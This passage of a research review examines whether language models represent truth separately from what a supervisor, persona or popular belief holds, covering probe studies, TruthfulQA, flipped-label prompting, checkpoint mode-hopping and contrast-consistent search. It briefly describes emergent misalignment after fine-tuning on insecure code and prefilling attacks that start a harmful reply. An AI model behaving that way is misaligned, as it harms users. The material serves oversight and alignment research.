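The researchers trained probes on prompts that named Alice. On these prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are almost always the same, so a probe could learn to track either. They then applied the probes to prompts that named Bob and scored them on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 means that a probe tracked the truth perfectly, and 0 means that it tracked Bob's answers instead.

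Probes from the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, even though the model went on to give Bob's wrong answer. Probes from later layers were less predictable and sometimes tracked the model's output. The algebra for negated statements suggests an explanation if we replace polarity with the model's upcoming answer. The model has presumably computed little of its answer by the middle layers, so the truth feature dominates there. Closer to the output, the representation of the upcoming answer becomes stronger and can reverse the probe's predictions.

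The choice of layer therefore matters a lot, and it has to be made without seeing Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance on Alice's prompts. For example, if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would use the first layer that reached 0.88.

They report results as the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced for students trained by weaker supervisors. For a probe, it is

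PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Both probes use the last layer and are scored against the truth. The best method compared each prompt's activations when followed by "true" and by "false", or by an equivalent pair of answers. It recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's.

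Probes could also detect Bob's rule when the model wasn't using it. Probes trained on Bob's prompts to predict his labels didn't simply follow the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing the two concepts side by side, and it suggests that the models represented both Alice's answer and Bob's, whichever name was in the prompt. Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered a "chameleon" hypothesis, in which only the truth or some typical persona's view is always present and the model adjusts it to suit the speaker. The transfer results from Bob's prompts to Alice's are some evidence against this, at least in models trained with just two characters.

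### From easy questions to hard ones

A supervisor can reliably label only the questions that people can check, so the researchers also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The measure of difficulty depended on the task. For arithmetic, it was mostly the size of the smaller number, and for questions about books, it was how few ratings readers had given the book.

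The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. On two tasks, regional capitals and books, the floor and ceiling were too close for this percentage to mean much. On the others, it ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% both for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere and for whether a review is positive. The percentage was generally higher for more capable base models. These results look better than the weak transfer from two-step to three-step equations that Poulis and colleagues found, but the quirky models had an advantage over models that have only been pretrained, because fine-tuning had taught them to answer hard questions correctly for Alice and so rewarded them for using a truth feature on those questions.

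The researchers could also tell when a model had stopped answering truthfully, without having seen an example of it. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, and flagged any later question whose pattern of outputs was unusual. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. However, the prompts also differed in the name, which may have produced part of the unusual pattern.

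The truth could be readable from the model's activations without having much influence on its answer. When the researchers reversed activations along the probes' directions, mean-difference directions changed the output more than the others did. But their effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where they tracked the truth best. The researchers suggest that the model may cope badly with altered activations in those layers, which makes the result hard to interpret.

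### What fine-tuning put there

The quirky models can show that truth and a systematic error coexist, but not which was easier to pick up after pretraining. The models learned to associate the name "Bob" with sums whose first digit is too high only during fine-tuning, which also trained them on correct answers. The strength of each feature therefore depends on the fine-tuning data as well as on what the models already had.

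Results on two of the tasks are weak evidence of an advantage for truth. In these tasks, Bob takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, and he accepts any author with the right first name for a book. The models had trouble learning these errors and stayed close to the truth even when answering for Bob. Mallen and colleagues compare this to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong student outperforms the weaker supervisor that labelled its data. The evidence is weak because Bob's rule about capitals gives the right answer on many questions, and because trouble learning an awkward rule about first names is little evidence of how a model would handle a misconception that appears throughout its pretraining data.

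The amount of fine-tuning may also matter. The main experiments used a method that makes only small, restricted changes to the weights. When the researchers let all the weights change, the share of the gap recovered by the best method fell from 76% to 69%. They also warn that the models had just one rule to learn for each character, so they didn't have to fit these rules in among large amounts of other knowledge. A base model is very unlikely to represent what Jennifer Aniston believes while processing unrelated text.

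### Playing a part without changing the facts

Using historical figures avoids part of this problem, because models learn about their beliefs in pretraining. Sturgeon and colleagues, whose comparison of the aether with other falsehoods appeared earlier, mainly studied role-play. They had two chat-trained models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, take on 15 personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

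In ordinary persona fine-tuning, the models learned from 300 questions answered in character. The fine-tuned Llama model presented itself as the right person 98% of the time. But on the same scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the scores of false statements that the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that people of the time also accepted scored 0.86.

The researchers compared this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. The misaligned Llama model gave harmful answers to only 6% of open-ended test questions, but false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible moved 0.28 towards true.

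The researchers tested whether these shifts affected behaviour by writing a false claim as the model's own reply and then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama. The middle row is for Open Character Training, a more thorough method that trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself.

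| Training | Shift of false statements towards the truth | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model fine-tuned to be Darwin might therefore assert that the aether carries light and then retract it when challenged, often while still speaking as Darwin. By contrast, persona-trained models defended 65% of the true statements their character would have accepted. The probe scores predicted which false claims a model would defend, although the correlation was weak (0.21). This is useful support for the probes because the two measurements have little in common.

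The +0.05 and +0.28 figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers outdated beliefs about science and the world, while the second covers the statements that moved most in the misaligned models. Neutral statements barely moved in those models. More training doesn't seem to explain the difference, because character training with the same amount of data had a smaller effect than emergent misalignment.

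Persona fine-tuning also gave the models little reason to accept the false statements. The 300 questions were the same for every persona and included "Who are you?" and "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?", which rarely call for a false scientific claim. By contrast, a supervisor who marks the goldfish myth as true rewards the student for that exact answer.

Training a model on text that presents claims as fact can change how true those claims score on a truth direction. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented documents each. The documents differed between copies in the motive they attributed to people who use AI, such as helping others or exploiting them. The researchers then applied a truth direction they had fitted on the original model using statements about cities and translations. In each copy, the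 account of AI users it had been trained on scored as more true than the rival accounts.

The difference may be that a role gives the model a speaker to attribute the claim to, whereas a news article or policy brief simply states it. A label of "true" with no name attached looks more like the article or brief. If so, a student trained on a supervisor's mistakes might come to represent them as facts instead of as one person's opinions, and a truth probe would be less useful for catching those mistakes.

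### How separate are truth and endorsement?

Sturgeon and colleagues found a belief direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. It came from a probe that distinguished believed falsehoods from rejected ones 95.2% of the time. A probe can therefore read from the activations whether people of an era would have believed a statement, and this feature is not the same as truth.

Some of that accuracy may come from how the researchers generated the statements. They asked a language model for outdated theories and medical beliefs in one case, and for invented historical claims and already debunked ideas in the other. A probe could learn to recognise a discarded theory without representing what Darwin would have thought of it. Garg's experiments on wording showed that a classifier given only the words would be a useful comparison.

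Truth and endorsement also weren't completely independent once a model took on a persona. Without a persona, the falsehoods the persona would believe and those it would reject had similar truth scores. At layer 30 of the Llama model, persona fine-tuning lowered the raw score of the rejected falsehoods by 1.67 and that of the believed ones by only 0.07, so the believed falsehoods scored clearly higher. At layer 56, the believed falsehoods scored higher for all 15 personas.

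This could mean that a little of the character's opinion leaks into the truth feature. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. When the researchers retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model and used the scale from 0 to 1, the gap at layer 56 disappeared for ordinary persona fine-tuning (−0.03) but was still 0.20 for Open Character Training. When they only put biographical facts about the character in Llama's prompt, controls also accounted for much of the gap. Facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts about other historical people and 0.33 for general encyclopedia facts.

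Despite these reservations, a model can represent what is true separately from what someone believes. The barista stories show this for beliefs that follow from what a character saw, and the quirky models show it for an invented error rule. The historical personas add some evidence for beliefs learned in pretraining. A student trained on a supervisor's labels could therefore learn to report either what is true or what the supervisor believes, but separate representations don't mean it will learn to report what is true.

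### A supervisor with no name in the prompt

The prompts about Noor, Bob and Darwin specify whose view is relevant, but a student normally sees a statement and a label, with no mention of the person who chose the label. Mallen and colleagues noted this and proposed experiments with more natural supervision, in which the prompt might contain no obvious sign of whether a label is reliable.

When no person is named, the model may fall back on a default speaker. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* offers rough evidence of how honest that speaker might be. In its experiment, Llama 3.2 3B answered questions as honest characters, such as a fact checker, and as deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor, and the activations were averaged for each character. These averages varied most along a direction that separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the default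 assistant was close to the honest ones. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that the default speaker's beliefs are true, since a well-meaning supervisor can honestly believe something false, such as the goldfish myth.

The missing experiment would measure how easily a probe can read the truth and a real supervisor's judgment from a base model's activations when the prompt names nobody. As in the barista stories, the test set would need equal numbers of true and false statements, with the supervisor accepting half of each. Researchers would train a probe for each feature on the same activations, with 10 labels, then 30, then 100, and see which became accurate with fewer labels. They could then fine-tune the model on the supervisor's ordinary labels and check whether it followed the feature that had needed fewer labels.

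A balanced set of 500 statements needs 250 that the supervisor misjudges. A supervisor who is wrong 8% of the time would have to judge about 3,100 statements to make that many mistakes, and probably more, because the mistakes have to be divided equally between true and false statements. The model must also know the right answer for each statement in the set.

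## Prompting tests: examples that fit both truth and popular belief

Researchers can also use a few-shot prompt to test which rule a model tends to follow, without changing any weights. They choose examples on which truth and popular belief agree, and add a statement on which they disagree. The model's answer for that statement shows which rule it inferred. The statements used here come from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*.

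| Statement | Truth | Popular belief | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France | true | true | true |
| The Renaissance began in Japan | false | false | false |
| The North Star is the brightest star in the night sky | false | true | none (the model predicts it) |

As in the earlier calculation with nats, examples that fit truth and popular belief equally well don't change the odds between them. In a base model, those odds therefore come from pretraining and the wording of the prompt. The examples can still rule out irrelevant rules, such as marking everything about Japan as true.

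Here too, the model must know the right answer, because a model that never learned that Sirius is brighter than the North Star will say "true" whether it is judging by truth or by popular belief.

### Larger models and common misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, and tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on them. Their default prompt was a list of ordinary trivia questions with answers, so most of its examples also fit both truth and popular belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror" and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

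| GPT-3 model and prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The first column shows the famous result that larger models did worse. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it avoided asserting anything false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. The small models scored higher partly because their answers contained very little information. The share of answers that were both true and informative was about the same in the three larger models.

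The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. The researchers wrote 437 of the questions by testing candidates on that model and discarding those it consistently got right. On the other 380, the average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored lowest, at 0.26.

Still, the wrong answers seem to be mostly misconceptions that the models learned from text. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. GPT-Neo/J, a model family that they hadn't used to select the questions, also got worse with size on the original questions.

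By early 2025 this trend had ended. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reported that scores now seemed to improve with size even among base models, and that the best chat model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. Base models still did substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, so training after pretraining probably explains much of the improvement.

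Besides the problem with negations, there is another reason to be cautious about high scores on the multiple-choice versions. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chandak and others fine-tuned a small language model on the answer choices alone, and it scored 83% without seeing the questions. Some of this could be real knowledge, since nobody needs the question to see that "vampires are not real" is true, but the model probably also relied on how the choices were worded.

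What a base model writes next is weak evidence about what it represents. In a document, a question about broken mirrors may well be followed by a mention of bad luck. Changing only the prompt raised the largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers from 12.5% to 58.1%. Compared with the default prompt, the "helpful" prompt mostly added true answers that were uninformative. These rose from about 2% to 37%, while answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

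A model may still have a truth-tracking feature when it repeats a myth, as the quirky models did when they gave Bob's answers. It may also reject a myth simply by copying one of the many web pages that debunk it.

### Wrong labels and the later layers

Prompts with wrongly labelled examples test how a model handles a conflict between its usual answer and the answer that fits the examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones up to 40 examples from each of 14 text-classification datasets. In the main condition, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so that all positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and all negative ones "positive". The models' accuracy generally fell as the number of examples grew. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, increasingly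 chose the specific wrong label that matched the examples, which shows that it had learned the error and was not just confused.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional answer partway through its computation. It takes the activations after some layer and applies the model's own final step to them, skipping the remaining layers. The method needs no training. Halawi and colleagues argue that a high logit lens score means more than a high probe score, because the answer must lie along a direction that the model itself uses to produce its output.

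In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels in the prompt were right or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what the researchers call critical layers. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones, so stopping the computation early improved accuracy when the labels were wrong. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy when the researchers disabled different components after layer 16.

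| Components disabled after layer 16 | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Everything | 64.0% | 47.7% |
| Attention heads only | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 65.8% | 38.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from disabling attention heads. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and made the model more likely to output those labels. Disabling these five heads reduced the gap between correct and wrong prompts by an average of 39%, while disabling five random heads had little effect.

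The results support the claim that early layers favour the usual meaning of the labels, but not the stronger claim that early layers favour truth and late layers favour the supervisor. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, stopping early no longer gave better than random accuracy. Disabling the late layers still left a gap of 16 points in GPT-J, down from 28. In the larger GPT-NeoX, it raised accuracy with wrong labels only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within one standard error.

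These prompts weren't ambiguous either, because the truth rule fit none of the examples. The experiment therefore shows that models can abandon the usual answer when all the evidence is against it. Halawi and colleagues also tried prompts in which half the labels were correct. After 40 examples, these lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 12 points, compared with 28 when all the labels were wrong. A supervisor who is right 92% of the time would provide much less evidence against the truth rule.

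### Truth against what sounds true

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports the test most similar to the ambiguous prompt at the start of this section. The researchers ran it on checkpoints, or copies saved throughout pretraining, of four base models: OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. Anyone can download the intermediate checkpoints and training data for both model families.

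The examples in the prompt are claims that are obviously true or obviously false. The test claims include 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. Each surprising truth follows eight examples, and each misconception follows 100. A model that has inferred the truth rule should accept the surprising truths and reject the misconceptions, while a model that goes by what sounds true should do the opposite.

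In both OLMo 3 and Apertus, the preference for truth jumped up and down between checkpoints rather than improving steadily with more training text, as one would expect. The researchers call this mode-hopping, and they found it in all six of their prompting tests. The most dramatic figures come from an arithmetic test in which the answers to the examples run 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the model can either do the next sum or continue the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model got 81% of the sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion (less than 1% more text) and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

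Several checks suggest that these jumps aren't just noise:

- On ten ordinary datasets, including broad knowledge questions, the same models' accuracy was stable.
- The researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so trouble with the answer format can't explain the jumps. The jumps also remained when they plotted the difference between the two probabilities instead of accuracy.
- They averaged every result over four random selections of examples.
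- One more training step barely changed the answers, even at a high learning rate, so the checkpoints weren't balanced on a knife edge.
- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps on the counting tests but didn't remove them.

These checks make a good case that something in the models changes. They don't establish that it is the preference for truth over what sounds true, because a third rule, repeating the label, also fits the prompt perfectly. In *generalization dynamics evals*, the dataset that the researchers released, every example before a surprising truth is labeled "False", and every example before a misconception is labeled "True".

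| Test claim | Label on every example | Truth | Sounds true | Repeat the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper | false | true | false | false |
| Frogs are reptiles | true | false | true | true |

The last two columns always agree, so a wrong answer could come from either rule. Copying is a serious alternative explanation, because the same models often copied a repeated answer in another of the paper's tests, where the examples had nothing to do with plausibility. Some of the jumps in the truth test could reflect jumps in how strongly a checkpoint copies.

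Right answers are more informative, because a model gives them only if it follows neither of the other rules. A checkpoint still has to do well on both sets, because one that had merely become more likely to say "True" would do better on the surprising truths, where "True" is always correct, and worse on the misconceptions. Mixing true and false examples in each prompt would remove most of these problems, and so would mixing the two kinds of test claim.

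### Scale and competing circuits

Larger models followed the intended rule more often across the suite, but they also jumped between rules, mostly on harder tasks. Smaller models were more likely to keep following the shallow rule. For example, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model stayed near 0% throughout pretraining on a test of counting the letter "r" in a word, where the examples all had the same answer. The advantage of size disappeared among models trained with the same amount of computation, so some of it may come from larger models having had more training in total.

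The researchers explain mode-hopping as a competition for capacity between circuits, which are groups of network components that together carry out a computation. On their account, a model learns shallow circuits early, such as ones that copy a repeated answer, and later learns circuits that generalise better. It has limited capacity for both, and the text it has processed most recently determines which circuits use that capacity.

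One experiment supports the part of the explanation about recent text. The researchers continued pretraining a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on text that had either helped or hurt performance on the arithmetic test in the original run. The text that had helped kept the model doing the sums, the text that had hurt kept it counting, and randomly chosen text left it switching between the two. But they ran this experiment only for arithmetic, and none of their experiments identified the competing circuits. Halawi and colleagues found copying heads, which are the sort of shallow circuit the explanation requires, but they found them in other models.

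Checkpoints that did well on one dataset mostly didn't do well on the others, which is evidence against a single switch between "shallow" and "deep" causing every jump. With flipped labels, the correlation across checkpoints between two datasets of film reviews was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic datasets it was near zero. Results on paraphrased versions of the same dataset did correlate strongly. So a checkpoint might follow the truth about frogs but popular belief about vaccines, and testing it on a few dozen claims about one subject wouldn't reveal the difference.

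### The same fine-tuning on different checkpoints

Mode-hopping also showed up after fine-tuning, which makes it more relevant to training on a supervisor's labels. In one experiment in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, researchers fine-tuned models on the distances from an unnamed city to other cities, then asked them which city it was. In another, which tested for emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer.

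The researchers also chose two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, one that had done well across their tests and one that had done badly, and gave both the same further training.

| Checkpoint | Science questions after training on mathematics | Resistance to prefilling attacks after general training |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 trillion tokens (did well) | 36.3% | 53% |
| 4.9 trillion tokens (did badly) | 29.8% | 21% |

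In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first words of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. The checkpoint trained on less text did better on both measures, and it also beat the final checkpoint from pretraining. This is decent evidence that prompting tests that take little compute can predict something about fine-tuning. But it covers only a handful of checkpoints, and none of the fine-tuning used labels that fit both truth and a supervisor's mistakes.

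An earlier version of *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* ends with the hope that a model with a strong tendency to generalise will fit weak human supervision by learning the truth. One test in the paper's own suite gives a reason for doubt. It uses flipped labels, much like those of Halawi and colleagues, and counts a model as generalising if it follows the labels and calls a good film bad. Halawi and colleagues treat the same behaviour as harmful imitation. A student that did this with an imperfect supervisor would learn the supervisor's systematic error. A checkpoint that is better at working out which rule produced the labels may therefore be more likely to learn the truth when the labels fit it, but also more likely to learn the supervisor's rule when they don't.

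### From "sounds true" to one supervisor's judgment

What sounds true is not the same as what a particular supervisor would say is true. Consider an electrician who remembers little school biology.

| Claim | True? | Sounds true? | Would the electrician say it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Renaissance began in Japan | no | no | no |
| Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper | yes | no | yes |
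| Frogs are reptiles | no | yes | yes |

The electrician judges claims about frogs by what sounds true, but not claims about silver, and could be more accurate still by looking things up. A model that doesn't favor plausible answers might therefore still learn the electrician's judgment, and a model that repeats plausible falsehoods may be bad at predicting an expert's. Plausibility is probably a good stand-in for the supervisor's judgment when the supervisor shares the most common misconceptions and answers quickly, and a poor one when the supervisor is a careful specialist.

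Even with that reservation, the jumps limit what we can conclude from testing a single model. If the relative salience of truth varies between neighbouring checkpoints, a finding that truth is more salient in a model may depend on when its developers stopped training. Suppose a larger model favours truth at 70% of its checkpoints and a smaller one at 40%. A researcher who tests one random checkpoint of each would find truth favoured only in the larger model 42% of the time, only in the smaller one 12% of the time, and no difference 46% of the time. The same caution applies to few-shot prompts that use a weaker model's labels, and to bootstrapped prompting, in which a model's own answers become the examples in its next prompt.

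## What is found when a method looks for truth without labels

A few-shot prompt rules out concepts that don't fit its examples. Unsupervised elicitation, the search without labels introduced in the first section, uses no correct examples, so it can't rule out concepts this way. It is appealing because there is no supervisor whose mistakes the model could learn, which matters most for questions that no person can answer reliably.

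Without labels, a method has very little to distinguish truth from other concepts. A researcher may ask for truth in the prompt, and the method can test for consistency under negation, but most people's opinions pass that test too. When several concepts pass, the method tends to return the one that stands out most in the model. These methods therefore measure salience, whether or not their inventors intended it.

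### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which most later work in this area builds on or argues with. It has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and save the activations at the last token.
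3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
4. Train a linear probe to turn each result into a probability that the version is true, using a loss that needs no labels.

The third step, normalisation, is needed because the most obvious difference between the two versions is their last word. Suppose that, along some direction, "Yes" adds 6 to the activation and "No" subtracts 6, while a true answer adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. Consider the questions "Does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain?" (it does) and "Does a goldfish forget everything within seconds?" (it doesn't).

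| Version | Before | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, "Yes" (true) | 7 | +1 |
| Mountain, "No" (false) | −7 | −1 |
| Goldfish, "Yes" (false) | 5 | −1 |
| Goldfish, "No" (true) | −5 | +1 |

The averages are 6 for "Yes" and −6 for "No". Once they are gone, only the difference between true and false remains.

For the fourth step, call the probabilities for the two versions *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. The loss for one question is the sum of

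consistency = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence = [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gives 0.5 for everything would meet that condition, so the confidence term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Here is the loss for four possible probes on the same two questions.

| Probe | Mountain: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Goldfish: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Average loss |
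|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the truth | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Follows popular belief | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accepts every version | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.71 |

The loss rules out the last two probes but can't separate truth from popular belief or from falsehood. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which side of the probe to call "true", so CCS could never score below 50%.

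CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made both answers equally common, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The four-point gain over asking directly is modest, but it was surprising that a method without labels worked at all.

In a section headed "Truth is a salient feature", the same paper reports that CCS often worked with few question pairs, and sometimes with one. A cruder method that doesn't test for consistency did almost as well, scoring 70.1%. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and splits the pairs by whether they fall above or below zero in that direction. Most of the success seems to come from writing the questions in pairs, which leaves truth as one of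 the few things that vary.

None of this separates truth from human judgment. The tasks were to decide whether a film review was positive, what a news story was about or how a short story should end, and almost any competent supervisor would give the official answer. One experiment looks more relevant, but its result may only reflect an unfamiliar prompt. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of direct answers from a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the model.

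### Any yes-or-no feature passes

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the consistency test doesn't single out truth even in principle. The questions can be sorted into two groups in any way, for instance by whether they contain an even number of letters. Suppose a probe outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for the even group and the reverse for the odd group. The consistency term is then [1 − (1 − 0)]² or [0 − (1 − 1)]², both of which are zero, and the smaller probability is always zero too, so no probe can have a lower loss. With 1,000 questions there are 2 to the power of 1,000 such groupings, and a probe for any of them scores as well as a probe for truth.

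A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. A trained probe's answers can be changed on any chosen set of questions by replacing both of its probabilities for each question with one minus their value. The consistency term stays the same because it squares the same number with its sign reversed. The original confidence term would change because it rewards only probabilities near zero, so Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected version that treats zero and one alike, which leaves the total loss unchanged.

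The theorems show that these rival probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. For example, a model probably has no activation direction for whether a text has an even number of letters. Burns argued that there are few truth-like features, and a proof about arbitrary groupings doesn't contradict that. But the proof does show that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth. Which probe training finds, among those the model's activations support, depends on inductive bias, so it has to be settled by experiment.

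### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran those experiments mostly on Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with the principal-component method and with k-means, which divides the activations into two clusters, and ran each method from 50 random starting points.

In the first experiment, each prompt about a film review had a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", added to the end. All the methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones on the unaltered prompts, but their accuracy was 50% on the altered ones. The principal-component and k-means methods sorted the altered prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy, but others didn't.

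Both versions of a question end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. The probe has to respond to a combination, either "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Normalisation doesn't remove this combination, because the combination averages to zero over all the "positive" versions. The intended probe also responds to a combination, either "positive" after a good review or "negative" after a bad one, so the two probes can't be told apart by their form.

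A comment under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post prompted by this puzzle, distinguishes basic features, which a model has a use for, from derived ones, which are combinations of other features. The commenter expects basic features to be more salient and notes that CCS relies on truth being basic, even though it is formally a combination. This expectation is reasonable, but the combination of "Banana" and "positive" is a derived feature with no obvious use, and in Chinchilla it was more salient than the sentiment of the review.

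The second experiment is more relevant to a supervisor's judgment. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies. It followed each review with Alice's opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random, and the question "What do you think?" The outputs of all three methods matched Alice's opinion and depended little on the review. This time the CCS probes agreed with each other.

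Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could be detecting whether two words match. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, and language models are very good at detecting repeated words. The result may therefore have nothing to do with representing anybody's beliefs, in which case it wouldn't show that a feature predicting the supervisor's judgment is more salient than one tracking truth.

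A third experiment avoided the repetition. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt explained that Alice is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company", but it didn't give her answer to the new question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, though they did fairly well on other texts. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic on both kinds of text.

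The prompt complicates this result because its last line begins "Alice says". Given the earlier text, the accurate way to finish that line is with the wrong topic. The probes that followed Alice had arguably found the truth about the text they were reading, while the rest had found the truth about companies. Even though the prompt strongly favours Alice's answer, more than half of the CCS probes still returned the real topic. It would be wrong to call this a win for the supervisor's judgment by counting only the probes that followed Alice.

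Farquhar and colleagues also tested TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, without adding a distraction. With a plain prompt, accuracy on Chinchilla was poor. It improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths, whether or not it attributed them to a professor. A warning about myths is relevant when the choice is between truth and popular belief, although they describe the result as sensitivity to irrelevant details. The result fits the earlier evidence that the prompt helps determine which concept is salient.

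### Attempts to remove the distraction

Farquhar and colleagues accept the objection to these experiments that real datasets don't end in "Banana", and they expect better methods to get past such crude distractions. Their deeper worry is that a model has many features for what other people believe, not just the few on Burns's list. They doubt that anyone could list the candidates and pick out the model's own view.

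Tuning a model to follow instructions seems to help somewhat. T5-FLAN-XXL, which has this tuning, resisted the random words better than the version without it. A single mention of Alice's opinion had little effect on the tuned model, and the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a clear result. One mention was enough for the base models, which are the relevant ones for a comparison about pretraining.

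*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing distracting features by dividing the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Suppose the combination of label and added word contributes +3 to "positive" versions ending in "Banana" and −3 to those ending in "Shed". The average over both groups is zero, so ordinary normalisation leaves this effect in place. Within the "Banana" cluster the average is +3, and subtracting it removes the effect.

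This depends on the clusters corresponding to the distracting feature, and it may not work for opinions. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems with a stated opinion in the prompt, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues replaced the weak consistency test with a more demanding one. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a whole set of labels in which the model can infer each label from all the others. For a set of labels *D*, it tries to maximise

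*U*(*D*) = *α* · Σ log *P*(label *i* | statement *i*, all other labelled statements) − (number of contradictions).

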